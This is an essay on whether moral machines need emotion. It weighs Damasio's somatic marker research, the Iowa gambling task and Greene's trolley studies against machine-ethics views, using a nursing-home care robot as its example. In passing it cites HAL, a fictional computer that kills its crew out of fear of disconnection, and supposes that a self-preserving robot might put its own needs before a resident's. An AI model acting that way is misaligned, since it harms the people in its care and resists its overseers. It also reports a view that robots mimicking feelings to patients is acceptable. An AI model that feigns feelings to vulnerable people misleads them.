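# The neuroscience of emotion as evidence that moral machines need affect

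## The argument from human emotion to moral machines

Machine ethics is the study of how to build machines that take moral considerations into account in their decisions. Its researchers disagree about whether such machines need something like emotion. An older tradition in moral philosophy would have said they don't. Wallach (2007), an ethicist at Yale, recalled growing up when the field still followed the Stoics in holding that good moral decisions come from dispassionate reason and that our animal nature is the enemy. On that view, a computer would seem to be a promising moral agent because it has no emotions. David Hume had held that morality rests on sentiment, and from the mid-1990s brain research made his view relevant to engineering. In 1997 Rosalind Picard, who founded the affective computing group at MIT, cited the neurologist Antonio Damasio in arguing that computers need emotion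 to decide rationally.

The argument has four steps:

1. People with impaired emotion decide badly, even when their intelligence is intact.
2. Emotion therefore does necessary work in human decisions, moral decisions included.
3. Machines face the same decisions, or soon will.
4. So machines need something that does this work.

Edge's *Caring Machines*, a short essay for general readers, gives the bluntest version of the argument. It starts from Damasio's patient Elliot, who kept his memory and mathematical ability after brain damage but struggled to choose a lunch, and concludes that "Making a decision requires emotion." It reasons that deciding means wanting one outcome more than another, and that wanting is emotional. No formula settles the choice between an apple and an orange, so people go by which they want more. A machine that thinks without feeling would therefore solve problems but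 never decide anything. This last step needs more argument, because a chess program ranks its moves and plays the highest-ranked one, and whether such a ranking amounts to wanting is the point in dispute.

The argument still appeals to people who build AI. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Dwarkesh Patel about a similar patient who took hours to choose his socks (*Ilya Sutskever*, 2025). Sutskever suggested that human emotion acts on something like a value function, which in machine learning is a learned estimate of how much reward will follow from a situation or action. He left open whether a language model could learn an equivalent from its training text.

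Critics dispute each step of the argument. Brain damage seldom removes only emotion. *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that the patient may have kept some emotion and lost some capacity for thought. Difficulty with everyday choices, such as socks and lunch, is also not obviously difficulty with moral judgment. In *Moral Rationalism on the Brain*, the philosopher Joshua May uses neurobiological evidence to argue that moral judgment depends essentially on reasoning about consequences, intentions and rules. May accepts that inference and affect are entangled in the brain, but denies that this favours the emotion side of the debate. Even if people need emotion for moral judgment, some other process might serve the same function in a machine.

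Most of the science comes from three bodies of work. In *Descartes' Error* (1994), Damasio tried to explain why patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex (vmPFC), a region low in the middle of the frontal lobes, could keep their intelligence and still make ruinous decisions. He proposed that learned bodily signals, which he called somatic markers, tag options as good or bad. He concluded that "feeling was an integral component of the machinery of reason" (quoted in First Things' *More Than Cool Reason*).

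Joshua Greene, a psychologist and philosopher at Harvard, developed a dual-process theory to explain why people judge some moral dilemmas so differently when the same number of lives is at stake. The theory, which he tested with thought experiments about runaway trolleys, attributes some moral judgments to automatic emotional responses and others to controlled reasoning.

In *The Emotion Machine* (2006), Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, set out to explain how a mind made of many simple processes can be so resourceful. He treated emotions as ways of thinking that the mind switches on when it recognises a type of problem that calls for them.

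In these works, Damasio and Greene were explaining people, and Minsky, who wanted to build thinking machines, was more interested in common sense than in good conduct. None of the three was making an argument about machine ethics. Other writers applied their ideas to moral machines, and Damasio later did so too.

### Affect, emotion and feeling

Suppose a care robot works in a nursing home, and a resident refuses his evening heart medicine. The robot can accept the refusal, ask again, call a nurse, or override him, for instance by hiding the tablet in his food.

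A human nurse in the same room would bring a good deal of **affect** to the decision. Affect is the broad class of evaluative states that includes emotions, moods, desires and preferences. The nurse's liking for this patient, her wish that he live and her irritability after a long shift are all affect. An **emotion** is a narrower kind of affect, such as fear, guilt or anger, that changes attention, thinking and readiness to act. If the patient turns grey, the nurse's fear fixes her attention on his face, puts the rest of the ward out of her mind and makes her reach for the call button. A **feeling** is the conscious experience of an emotion, such as what the fear is like for her. Damasio ties feeling more closely to the body. He defines it as the perception of the body's state, according to the outline of his book titled *Descartes Error*.

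The robot may have none of this, but its designers could still give it a signal that rises as the patient's condition worsens, interrupts the medicine round and makes the robot more likely to call for help. That would be an **affect-like process**, a process in a machine that serves some of the functions emotion serves in people, whether or not the machine feels anything. Even a simple process can qualify. *If our aim is to build morality into an artificial agent* (2023) discusses a "cognitive emotion" that would consist of added weight on something such as human life. Such a weight would help rank outcomes, which is one function of emotion, but would not serve the others.

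An **artificial moral agent** is a machine designed to take moral considerations into account when it decides what to do. An example is a robot that weighs a resident's right to refuse medication against the harm of a missed dose, unlike a pill dispenser that beeps at six o'clock.

### Three senses of "need" and four purposes

Someone who thinks the care robot needs emotion might mean only that it needs to know what other people feel. It has to tell whether the resident has thought the matter over or is frightened of an unfamiliar tablet. Few people in the debate dispute this. Wallach thought it very important that robots caring for the elderly at home be able to read emotion and confusion in people's faces. Some members of the public want only this. *Human preferences for cognitive and emotional capabilities in robots* describes a survey in which seven responses (8.3%) were requests for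 a robot that understands human states but has no feelings of its own.

A stronger claim is that the robot needs an affect-like process of its own. A robot could know that the resident is afraid without giving his fear any weight, just as a con artist may read fear very well. Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues (2023), a team that includes Damasio, argue that current work on artificial empathy promotes sociopathic behaviour because it concentrates on the cognitive and performative side and overlooks affect. Their remedy is a machine that is "artificially vulnerable". *Artificial consciousness* reviews a related proposal by Kingson Man and Damasio that a machine that has to keep its own internal condition within bounds could acquire a source of motivation and a way of evaluating its behaviour, much as feelings provide them in living things. The con artist example shows that the worry is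 real, but not that vulnerability is the only remedy, since a designer might instead make reducing the resident's distress one of the robot's goals. A machine built to preserve itself might also put its own needs before the resident's.

The most demanding claim is that the robot needs to feel emotion, which would require it to be conscious. That would raise a moral problem of its own, because a machine that can feel fear can presumably suffer. For this reason, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger has called for a moratorium until 2050 on research into artificial consciousness.

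The purpose of the emotion also matters. One purpose is reaching the right verdict, in this case on whether to respect the refusal. Another is acting on that verdict, since the robot might conclude that it should call a nurse but carry on with its round instead. Similarly, *The Artificial Moral Advisor* (Giubilini and Savulescu, 2017) cites Damasio for the observation that people who lose normal sympathy, shame and guilt after brain damage may know how they should behave but fail to do it. A third purpose is learning values. A nurse may have learned to take refusals seriously partly through guilt at having once ignored one, and a robot without guilt would have to learn this another way. Finally, emotion might be necessary for being a responsible moral agent, one that it makes sense to blame if the resident dies.

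The brain evidence bears mainly on verdicts, action and learning, because researchers can observe how an injury changes these. It is much less useful for understanding responsibility, which depends on contested ideas about consciousness, intention and free will. Philosophers of machine ethics also often set responsibility aside. Graff (2024) distinguishes a full moral agent from a system that is merely competent, meaning that it reliably picks a morally acceptable option across some range of situations. A care robot could be competent in this sense even if it would be wrong to blame it for its actions.

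The claim that machines need emotion is therefore incomplete without a stated purpose and sense of "need". The robot may have to recognise fear to reach the right verdict about the tablet. The claim that it must feel fear to be answerable for that verdict is separate and requires different evidence.

### Positions in machine ethics

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen hold that whether a moral machine needs affect depends on its role. Wallach, Allen and Franklin (2011), in *Consciousness and Ethics*, list "suprarational" capacities, meaning those beyond reasoning that moral decisions may draw on. These capacities include emotions, empathy, sociability, consciousness, a body that engages with its surroundings, and a theory of mind (the understanding that other people have their own beliefs and intentions). A machine in a tightly bounded domain may need none of them, but one that deals with people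 socially, as a care robot plainly does, will need several.

They also describe how a machine might do some of this. LIDA, Stan Franklin's computer model of human cognition, contains small programs called codelets that search the current situation for features that matter. Thousands of codelets could search for morally relevant features. Codelets with related findings form coalitions, which compete for attention. The model broadcasts the winning coalition's content to the rest of the system, which then selects an action. Franklin estimates that this cycle repeats five to ten times a second. In the nursing home, "the resident looks frightened" could win out over "the round is running late", which is roughly what the nurse's fear does for her. Wallach and colleagues concede that only building such systems will show how well the parts work together.

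Wallach asked whether machines would lose some of their advantages over people if they were given feelings. A computer might consider many more options than a person can, and it need not be greedy or prone to emotional hijacking.

The philosopher Susan Leigh Anderson and the computer scientist Michael Anderson argue that a robot should follow an ethical principle and should not have emotions, because people get carried away by their feelings and behave unethically. The robot must still recognise the feelings of the people around it and deal with them properly. The Andersons make this case in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), in which eight authors give their separate views. In response to the evidence from Damasio's patients, they say that evolution may have reached decision-making by a roundabout route in humans, but a machine does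 not have to follow that route if it is designed to learn from errors and to decide with limited time and knowledge.

The Andersons have built something close to the care robot. Their article in Scientific American describes a robot that follows an ethical principle for how often to remind a patient to take medicine. A doctor enters when the dose is due, how much harm missing it could cause, how much good it should do, and how long the harm or the loss of benefit would take to occur. As the hours pass, the program updates its scores for three duties: avoiding harm, doing good and respecting the patient's autonomy. It reminds the patient once reminding scores better than staying silent, and it alerts a human overseer once the stakes reach a critical level. It cannot force the patient to take the dose. The principle came from a learning program that the Andersons trained on four cases of patients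 refusing treatment. The learning program then gave the answer that ethicists agree on in the fourteen other possible cases of that type.

This is good evidence that a machine can reach sound verdicts without emotion in a domain where people have already made many of the moral judgments. Here, the designers chose the duties and the doctor supplies the numbers. Graff doubts that the approach extends much further, because relationships vary in too many ways for any finite set of rules to capture. Whether a healthcare robot should alert a patient's family, for example, depends on the patient's competence and how overbearing the family is, among much else. On Graff's account, a competent person handles such cases with a practical skill, close to perception, for seeing which features matter. Graff still allows that moral machines may be feasible in restricted domains, which is close to Wallach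 and Allen's view.

Erica Neely, one of the Andersons' co-authors, points out that utilitarianism, Kantian ethics and virtue ethics do not specifically require the ability to feel, though an ethics of care may. Alejandro Rosas, another co-author, would let care robots mimic feelings because patients are otherwise unlikely to feel cared for. He holds that this is not deception if the robot genuinely follows ethical principles. The Andersons think it is wrong to fool vulnerable people into believing that a robot has feelings for them.

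Research at the University of Helsinki gives Rosas some support. Researchers there compared people's judgments of human and robot nurses who either forced medication on a patient or did not. According to Medical Xpress (2022), the findings suggest that patients will want human sensitivity and empathy from medical AI before they find its decisions as acceptable as a person's. However, these findings concern acceptance, and people could accept a bad decision from a robot.

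Alberto Giubilini and Julian Savulescu propose keeping the useful functions of emotion and dropping its biases. Their artificial moral advisor would be dispassionate software that gathers facts, applies the user's own moral criteria within some basic limits, and recommends what to do. They argue that emotions matter for moral judgment because of the functions they perform, and they discuss four. Two of these are standing in for calculations that people lack the time or capacity to make, and drawing attention to morally relevant features of a situation. The advisor would take over both. To show why it should, they give the example of disgust, which can flag antisocial behaviour quickly but also predicts condemnation of homosexuality, where it need not track anything morally relevant.

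The other two functions are approving of a moral judgment and being moved to act on it. Giubilini and Savulescu admit that the advisor cannot replace emotion in approving of a judgment. To help users act well, they suggest sensors that warn them when anger or low blood sugar may be distorting their conduct, but the motive still has to come from the user. This works for an advisor because a person is always there to supply what the software lacks. If the nurse consults it about the resident's tablet, she can endorse the advice and follow it. A care robot alone on the night shift has no such person, so its designers would have to build in something that makes it act on its verdicts.

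## Damasio's somatic markers and the patients who could not decide

### How a somatic marker works

The somatic marker hypothesis is Damasio's account of how emotion helps people choose. Linquist and Bartol, in *Two Myths About Somatic Markers*, illustrate the mechanism with a child who chases a ball into the road and gets a stern scolding from her mother. The scolding produces a bodily state of distress, perhaps a racing heart and a tight stomach. The amygdala, a small structure deep in the brain, is necessary for this first response. The vmPFC then links the bodily state to the situation of the ball and the road. The next time the ball rolls away, the vmPFC reactivates the state, which discourages her from chasing it. She hesitates before she has reasoned about traffic, and may not be aware of why.

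Damasio also proposed an "as-if body loop", in which the brain simulates the bodily state without producing it in the body. According to *Unconscious knowledge*, a survey of research on what people know without being aware of it, the brain uses this loop more often than not.

Damasio thought reasoning would be unworkable without somatic markers. Someone who chose only by calculating costs and benefits would take far too long, or get lost in the calculation and never decide. Markers reduce the work by counting for or against options early. He also thought they help hold attention and working memory on whatever they mark.

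### Elliot's judgment and his conduct

Damasio developed the hypothesis to explain the case of Elliot, which *The Somatic Marker Hypotheses* (Colombetti, 2008) retells from the original case report. Elliot was 35 and a successful accountant when surgeons treating a brain tumour removed his vmPFC on both sides. He was back at work three months later, but soon ignored his relatives' warnings, put all his money into a partnership with a man his company had fired, and went bankrupt. He lost a series of jobs through lateness and disorganisation, and two marriages ended. Getting ready for work took him about two hours. Choosing a restaurant could take longer, because he compared each one's seating plan, menu and management.

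Elliot did well in the laboratory. In 1991 Jeffrey Saver and Damasio gave him five tests of social and moral reasoning, which Linquist and Bartol examine one by one. He thought of more ways to get a friend to watch a different television programme than the comparison group did, and listed more consequences of keeping money that a bank teller had overpaid. His plans for goals such as making friends in a new neighbourhood were unusually relevant, and he reasoned about moral dilemmas as well as a typical adult. In an earlier interview he considered the case of a psychiatrist who refused to treat a castaway because the man had killed his companion for food. Elliot thought the refusal was wrong because a psychiatrist's duty is to treat patients, not to judge whether they should be treated.

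These results are a problem for anyone who cites Elliot to show that moral verdicts require emotion, because his verdicts were sensible even though his conduct was impaired. Saver and Damasio reported that he was reluctant to choose in the moral dilemmas and needed prompting. However, Linquist and Bartol point out that Saver and Damasio gave no measurements of this hesitation, and that the 1985 case report had described him answering such questions without hesitating. Later studies found that patients with similar damage give unusual verdicts on some dilemmas, but that result matters more for Greene's theory.

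In 1999 the neuropsychologist Steven Anderson, with Damasio and other colleagues, described two adults who had suffered prefrontal damage before they were 16 months old. Both had normal basic cognitive abilities, but they behaved badly towards other people and ignored the future consequences of their decisions. Unlike Elliot, they also did poorly on tests of social and moral reasoning. Anderson and colleagues suggested that the early damage had stopped them from learning moral rules, whereas Elliot had 35 years to learn them before his operation.

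This is the best evidence from brain damage that people need emotion to learn values, even if they can later state those values without it. But it comes from only two patients, and the damage may have impaired other kinds of learning too. It also leaves open whether a machine could learn moral rules another way, such as from instruction or examples.

### The Iowa gambling task

Damasio's group wanted a laboratory test that was closer to real decisions than questions about imaginary ones. His postdoctoral student Antoine Bechara devised a card game, which the group published in 1994. The player starts with a $2,000 loan of play money and turns over cards from four decks, one at a time, aiming to make as much money as possible. Every card wins something, and some cards also carry a loss. Players have to discover the payoffs for themselves:

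| Deck | Win on each card | Losses in every ten cards | Net result of ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | Five, totalling $1,250 | −$250 |
| B | $100 | One of $1,250 | −$250 |
| C | $50 | Five, totalling $250 | +$250 |
| D | $50 | One of $250 | +$250 |

Healthy players tried all four decks and at first preferred A and B. Between about the 20th and the 40th card they switched to C and D, and they finished the 100-card game ahead. Patients with vmPFC damage began the same way but never switched, and ended with a loss.

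In 1996 the group also measured skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats slightly and so indicates arousal. The patients and the comparison players, some of whom had damage elsewhere in the brain, all responded after winning or losing money. Only the comparison players also responded before they turned a card, and their responses were stronger before they chose from a bad deck. Damasio's group interpreted these anticipatory responses as somatic markers that warned players against the bad decks.

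A third experiment, in 1997, added questions about what the players knew. Healthy players began to choose well before they could say which strategy was best. Some of the patients eventually worked out which decks were bad but kept choosing from them. Elliot showed the same gap between knowledge and conduct in his life. The game involves only the player's own money, though, so at most it supports a claim about decisions in general.

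### Disputes over the task

The 1997 result depends on healthy players choosing well without knowing why. In *A reexamination of the evidence for the somatic marker hypothesis*, Maia and McClelland (2004) repeated the game with healthy players but replaced the original open questions with a detailed questionnaire, given after every ten cards from the 20th onwards. Players who were choosing well could nearly always report enough about the decks to explain their choices. Conscious knowledge could therefore explain the good choices that Damasio's group attributed to markers.

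Bechara, Damasio and colleagues (2005), in *The Iowa Gambling Task and the somatic marker hypothesis*, replied that Maia and McClelland had tested no patients and had not measured skin conductance. They also argued that markers, conscious or not, operate between what a person knows and what the person does. That argument fits the patients who knew which decks were bad and still chose from them, but it makes the hypothesis less about unconscious guidance than the 1997 paper had suggested.

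In *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge but not differential somatic activity*, Fernie and Tunney (2013) recorded skin conductance in healthy players and, after every ten cards, asked them what they knew. The players did well, but their anticipatory responses did not differ between good and bad decks, either before or after the players could describe the difference. A later experiment, reported in *Testing the somatic marker hypothesis in decisions-from-experience with non-stationary outcome probabilities*, changed the payoffs during play and also found no support for the hypothesis.

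Even where anticipatory responses appear, they may be reactions to the prospect of a big win or loss rather than warnings, because the bad decks in the original game involve larger sums. Colombetti describes a test of this by Tomb and colleagues (2002), who changed the payoffs so that the good decks had the larger wins and losses. Healthy players then responded more strongly before choosing from the good decks.

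The patients' failure has other possible explanations. Stocco and Fum (2007) list work by Lesley Fellows and Martha Farah among the challenges to the standard account of their deficit. Fellows and Farah noticed that decks A and B look better at first, so players have to unlearn an early preference. When they reordered the cards to remove this early advantage, patients with vmPFC damage no longer did worse than healthy players. The patients' difficulty may therefore be in reversing what they have learned rather than in attaching value to options.

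Colombetti's main objection is that Damasio conflated two hypotheses. The general hypothesis is that somatic markers are bodily preferences that people need in order to choose anything, so someone without them would dither, as Elliot did over restaurants. The specific hypothesis is that markers allow people to take account of long-term consequences, so someone without them would be impulsive, as Elliot was with his savings.

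She argues that the gambling task supports neither. It cannot test foresight, because a player who cared only about the next card would also abandon decks A and B once their losses mounted. It also doesn't show that people without markers lack preferences, since the patients reliably preferred the bad decks. Patients with damage to both amygdalae lacked even the responses that follow a win or loss, and they too kept choosing, mostly from the bad decks.

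Linquist and Bartol divide the hypothesis much further, into at least 38 versions that differ on whether markers are necessary or merely helpful, whether they improve speed or accuracy, and which stage of a decision they affect. They find a narrow version most plausible. Since Elliot could generate options, foresee consequences and reach moral conclusions, they suggest that markers contribute little to these core stages. Markers might instead alert people that they need to make a decision, or motivate them to carry it out.

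An early experiment by Damasio's group is consistent with the alerting role. Patients with vmPFC damage showed no skin response when they silently looked at disturbing or erotic pictures, but responded normally when they described the pictures aloud, so they could still react to the content. Linquist and Bartol admit that the case for their version is only suggestive, and much of it comes from one patient. If they are right, a machine modelled on these findings would need something that made it notice moral problems and act on its conclusions, but it would not need emotion to work out what is right.

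### Whether a body is necessary

If bodily signals guide decisions, people who receive fewer of them should decide badly. Colombetti reports two studies that tested this with the gambling task. Patients with pure autonomic failure, who lose much of the nervous system's automatic control over functions such as heart rate and sweating, did better than healthy players. Patients with spinal cord injuries did about as well as healthy players.

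Damasio can answer that these patients still had the as-if loop, so their brains could simulate the missing signals. Both research teams accepted that this was possible, and added that other bodily signals might have reached the brain. Colombetti objects that if a marker can be a change in the heart, skin, muscles or hormones, or a simulation of any of these, then almost no experiment could show that someone had decided without one.

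The reply also weakens the argument about machines, because if a simulated bodily state can guide a choice as well as a real one, a machine might need only the simulation. Damasio has continued to stress the body. The self-regulating machines that he and Kingson Man proposed would have an "artificial equivalent of feeling", according to SelfAwarePatterns' *Add feelings to AI to achieve general intelligence* (2019). A defender of this approach could say that the human brain simulates states it first learned from a real body, so a machine would need a body at least while it was learning. Researchers could use the gambling task to test whether that is true of simple choices.

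### A learner without a body

Suppose a program plays the card game by keeping one number for each deck, its estimate of what the next card is worth. Every number starts at zero. After each card the program applies a standard rule from reinforcement learning:

new value = old value + learning rate × (reward − old value)

The reward is the card's win minus any loss. The learning rate, here 0.1, sets how far one card moves the deck's estimated value. The first card from deck B wins $100, so the estimate rises from 0 to 10. The second also wins $100 and adds a tenth of the remaining difference of 90, bringing the estimate to 19. After eight cards it is about 57. The ninth card wins $100 and loses $1,250, a reward of −1,150, and the estimate drops to about −64.

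*Is deck C an advantageous deck in the Iowa Gambling Task?* gives the order of wins and losses in the original game. If the program draws from the four decks in rotation, its values, rounded to whole dollars, develop as follows:

| Deck | After 2 cards from each | After 8 cards from each | After 10 cards from each |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 19 | 8 | −32 |
| B | 19 | 57 | −47 |
| C | 10 | 17 | 14 |
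| D | 10 | 28 | 8 |

The program would favour decks A and B at the start and C and D after 40 cards, much as healthy players do. It has no body and calculates no further ahead than the next card, which supports Colombetti's point about foresight.

One weakness of the rule is that it gives more weight to recent cards. If the program kept sampling all the decks, B's run of wins would return it to first place before its next big loss. A lower learning rate largely prevents this but slows learning. People may also be overly swayed by frequent wins. In *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data*, Chiu, Huang and colleagues (2022) concluded that how often each deck won or lost drew players into shortsighted choices, and that the data could not show whether emotion or knowledge guided them.

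Whether the program has an affect-like process depends on how many of emotion's functions such a process must perform. The program's values come from experience, mark options as better or worse, and bias later choices. A somatic marker does the same, so the values qualify in a minimal sense. But they do not redirect the program's attention, interrupt it or prepare it for action, as fear does for a nurse. The example suggests that a machine needs some way to evaluate its options, but that for a task like this it needs neither a body nor a feeling to do so.

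It also leaves out the hard part of a moral decision, because the game supplies the reward in dollars. If a care robot learned this way, someone would have to decide how to score the result of hiding a tablet in a resident's food, and that decision would involve most of the moral judgment.

### From Damasio's patients to machines

Rosalind Picard applied Damasio's findings to computers within a year of *Descartes' Error*. In her 1995 report *Affective Computing*, she suggested that emotion saves people from an endless logical search. She thought that a robot governed by Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics would face conflicts it could not resolve by logic, and would be "severely handicapped" in making decisions, much like Damasio's patients. But she proposed computers that recognise or express emotion, such as a piano teacher that notices a pupil's frustration. She set aside machines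 that act on emotions of their own, citing HAL, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* that becomes afraid of disconnection and kills most of its crew. According to its publisher, her later book of the same title went further and argued that genuinely intelligent computers must "have" emotions.

In her Edge essay *Caring Machines*, the neuroscientist Abigail Marsh drew a stronger conclusion from Elliot. She compared him to people with severe depression who stay in bed because they expect no pleasure from anything. She argued that unfeeling machines would be just as passive, so people need not fear them. If engineers built machines that feel, she added, they would also have to make them care about others, more like dolphins than sharks. Her claim about passivity is hard to reconcile with programs trained by reinforcement learning, which may take thousands of actions toward a goal. Marsh could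 reply that these programs do want something, but then wanting would not require the feelings she describes.

Ilya Sutskever was more cautious when he compared emotion to a value function in his November 2025 interview with Patel. In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, he said, a program learns nothing until it has finished a long task and received a score. A value function provides an earlier estimate of how well it is doing. A chess player who loses a piece, for example, knows at once that something went wrong. He added that evolution may have hard-wired emotion to play this role, and that emotions are useful in so many situations because they are simple.

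Later in the interview, Sutskever said that anything a value function makes possible "you can do without, just more slowly". If the same is true of emotion, a machine could learn to decide well without it, given enough time and computing power, and emotion would be efficient but not necessary. The comparison with the patient is also imperfect, because Sutskever was talking about slow learning, whereas the man who took hours to choose his socks was slow to make a choice he had presumably made thousands of times.

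All three assume that the patients decided badly because they had lost emotion. Aaron Sloman, a philosopher and AI researcher at the University of Birmingham, had been objecting to that inference since 1998. In *Damasio's Error*, he compares it to an argument about cars. A dead battery stops the horn from working and the car from starting, but it does not follow that a car needs a working horn to start, since both depend on the battery. Emotion and good decisions might likewise both depend on something in the frontal lobes without depending on each other.

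As Sloman acknowledges, this shows only that Damasio's inference is invalid, and his conclusion could still be true. A better test would remove emotion without damaging anything else that decisions depend on. The patients with autonomic failure come closest to that, and they played the card game well, but they had lost bodily responses, not emotion as a whole.

Sloman also doubts that somatic markers could explain the emotions that matter most in social life. A person can admire someone's courage while envying his wealth, or grieve for years while bodily states come and go. A theory of moral emotion has the same difficulty with guilt, which concerns a particular wrong done to a particular person, because a bodily state alone does not specify the wrong or the person.

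Sloman (2004) also objects, in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, that if "emotion" covers every goal and preference, the claim that intelligence needs emotion is trivial, because nobody denies that choosing requires preferences. If the word means states in which one process disrupts another, as when panic interferes with thinking, he argues that the claim is false, because such states often get in the way of sensible decisions. The card-playing program shows how easily the argument can switch between these meanings, since its four numbers are preferences of a sort but few people would call them emotions.

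A more modest claim avoids both problems. In 1981 Sloman and Monica Croucher argued that an intelligent robot with limited resources in a fast-changing environment would need mechanisms that can detect an urgent problem and interrupt whatever it is doing. These mechanisms would make emotional states possible, but only as a side effect. The alarm signal that interrupts the care robot's medicine round is one such mechanism. It is worth building because residents can deteriorate quickly while the robot is busy elsewhere, and that reason would hold even if Damasio were wrong about Elliot.

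## Greene's two processes and what they imply for machines

Elliot's bad decisions were mostly about his own money, jobs and marriages. Joshua Greene's dual-process theory is about moral judgments, so it bears more directly on whether a machine would need affect to tell right from wrong.

### The switch and the footbridge

Greene started from the trolley problem. In the switch case, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people, and a bystander can divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Most people think diverting it is acceptable. In the footbridge case, the only way to save the five is to push a large man off a bridge into the trolley's path, which will kill him. Most people think pushing him is wrong, although the numbers are the same.

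According to Greene, the thought of pushing the man sets off an automatic, negative emotional response, but the thought of pulling a lever does so weakly or not at all. Controlled reasoning, which takes effort, compares five deaths with one and favours acting in both cases. In the switch case, there is little emotional response to oppose it. In the footbridge case, the two processes conflict, and the emotional response usually determines the judgment.

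Greene calls the refusal to push a characteristically deontological judgment, one that people most naturally justify by rights or duties, such as the duty not to kill. He calls approval of pushing a characteristically utilitarian judgment, one that people most naturally justify by impartially weighing the harms and benefits to everyone. The labels apply to the answers, so someone can give a utilitarian answer without believing in utilitarianism.

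### Evidence from scans, patients and a distracting task

Greene and his colleagues published their first test in 2001. In each of two experiments, nine people had their brains scanned while they worked through 60 dilemmas, some moral and some not. The researchers called a moral dilemma "personal" if the action would seriously injure a particular person or group and would not merely deflect an existing threat. The footbridge case is personal and the switch case is impersonal. In *Dual-Process Morality and the Personal/Impersonal Distinction*, Greene (2009) admitted that this definition had been a guess at what separates the two cases.

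Personal dilemmas produced more activity in areas that researchers then associated with emotion, including the medial prefrontal cortex, while impersonal dilemmas produced more in areas associated with working memory. *Untested Assumptions and Tenuous Evidence* (Quinlan and Cohen, 2025) points out that the scans compared types of dilemma, not types of answer, so they could not show that emotion produced the refusals. A 2004 follow-up did compare answers. When people approved of a personal harm, they had more activity in an area associated with cognitive control, but also in one that the team had linked to emotion.

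Studies of people with brain damage are a better test of cause. In *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (2007), Koenigs, Young and colleagues gave 50 scenarios to six people with vmPFC damage, 12 people with damage elsewhere in the brain and 12 healthy people. The team, which included Damasio, chose patients whose intelligence was largely intact. All six people with vmPFC damage had weak skin responses to emotional pictures and reduced empathy, embarrassment and guilt.

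The three groups did not differ significantly on the 18 non-moral and 11 impersonal scenarios. The patients also agreed with the comparison groups' nearly unanimous answers to eight of the 21 personal scenarios, for example that they would not abandon a baby to avoid the burden of caring for it. The patients differed from both groups on the other 13, such as whether to smother a baby to save a number of people. In those scenarios, their odds of endorsing the harm were 4.7 times those of the healthy group and 5.4 times those of the other brain-damaged group. If healthy people endorsed a harm half the time, the patients would endorse it about 82% of the time.

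This is the most direct evidence that emotion affects moral verdicts, but the patients had not lost all emotion. In a bargaining game, vmPFC patients rejected unfair offers unusually often, which Koenigs and colleagues attribute to poorly controlled anger. Sloman's objection to Damasio applies here too, because the damage may have impaired something else that both emotion and verdicts depend on. Finally, participants reported what they would do in the scenarios, and some people might do something they think is wrong.

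The third study, from 2008, tested the reasoning side of the theory. Greene and his colleagues gave 82 students difficult personal dilemmas, with and without a distracting task. Digits scrolled below the dilemma, and the students pressed a key whenever they saw a 5. The task slowed utilitarian answers by about three-quarters of a second and did not slow deontological ones, as expected if only utilitarian answers depend on controlled reasoning. But the theory also predicts fewer utilitarian answers under distraction, and the students gave them just as often. Scientific American's *Between a Rock and a Hard Place* suggests another explanation for the delay. Utilitarian answers often depend on numbers, so a stream of digits might make people recheck how many lives are at stake.

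Larger experiments have provided little support for the theory. *Intuition and Moral Decision-Making* (2016) reports two experiments with about 1,400 participants in total. Neither distraction nor time pressure significantly changed the share of utilitarian answers. Across 68 studies that tried to encourage or hinder deliberation, with about 14,000 participants in total, the average effect was tiny and not statistically significant.

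### Opposite lessons for machines

People who think moral machines need affect can read the patient study as a warning. Suppose one resident of the nursing home shouts all night and keeps twenty others awake, and the care robot could sedate him without his consent. A robot that only added up benefits might do it. A human nurse would probably be held back by an aversion that, on this reading, a machine without affect would lack.

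People who want to leave emotion out of moral machines can cite the same study. If a gut reaction leads someone to let five people die because of how a sixth would have to be killed to save them, a machine without gut reactions might judge better. This argument fits the Andersons' complaint that feelings carry people away, and Giubilini and Savulescu's example of disgust.

Each side has assumed an answer to the footbridge case. Whether the patients lost something valuable or a bias depends on whether refusing to push is right, which brain scans cannot settle. The patient study also leaves open whether restraint has to come from emotion. Koenigs and colleagues suggest that the patients rejected the eight uncontroversial harms by relying on explicit norms they still knew. A designer could likewise give the robot a rule against sedating people without consent, although the rule would need exceptions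 for emergencies, which the robot would have to recognise.

Greene writes in the abstract of his talk *Beyond Point-and-Shoot Morality* (2013) that good moral judgment "in the real world requires both" processes. He compares the brain to a camera with automatic settings, such as "portrait" and "landscape", and a manual mode. Emotional responses are the automatic settings, and conscious reasoning is the manual mode. In his Edge talk he says the automatic settings work well most of the time but cannot do anything new. The manual mode is slow and easy to get wrong, but it can in principle do anything.

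In a later article, Greene (2014) argues that moral psychology favours certain forms of consequentialism, theories that judge actions by their results. He says it would take a "cognitive miracle" for people to have reliable instincts about unfamiliar moral problems, so they should rely more on reasoning there. This suggests that the care robot should use trained responses for routine refusals of medicine and explicit reasoning for situations its designers never foresaw.

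The robot would then have to tell familiar problems from unfamiliar ones. Dale (2020), in *Neurons and normativity*, criticises Greene's notion of unfamiliarity. The notion can be hard to apply to cases like the shouting resident's, because sedatives are modern but people have long overridden one person for the comfort of others.

### Objections and Greene's replies

In 2001, Greene's team reported that people took longer to approve of personal harms than to reject them, apparently because reasoning had to overcome emotion. This was early evidence for the two processes, but Jonathan McGuire and colleagues reanalysed the data in 2009 and found that the difference came entirely from a few dilemmas. These described harms with no good utilitarian rationale, which nearly everyone rejected quickly.

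Greene accepted the reanalysis and called it excellent detective work. He replied that the 2008 study had used only dilemmas with a real conflict, and that his theory did not depend on the personal/impersonal distinction. The two processes could exist even if he had misidentified what triggers the emotional one.

The philosopher Selim Berker argued in 2009 that neuroscience adds no support to Greene's case for consequentialism. To dismiss the reluctance to push as a bias, Greene has to assume that it responds to something morally irrelevant, such as the use of physical force. That assumption is a moral judgment, which a brain scan cannot establish. Greene accepts that he needs a moral premise, but replies that experiments reveal influences people would not otherwise notice. In one, about twice as many people approved of dropping the man through a trapdoor by remote switch as approved of pushing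 him by hand. Few would defend that difference once aware of it. This is a fair reply, but it relies on an experiment about behaviour, so it does not answer Berker's doubt about the brain scans.

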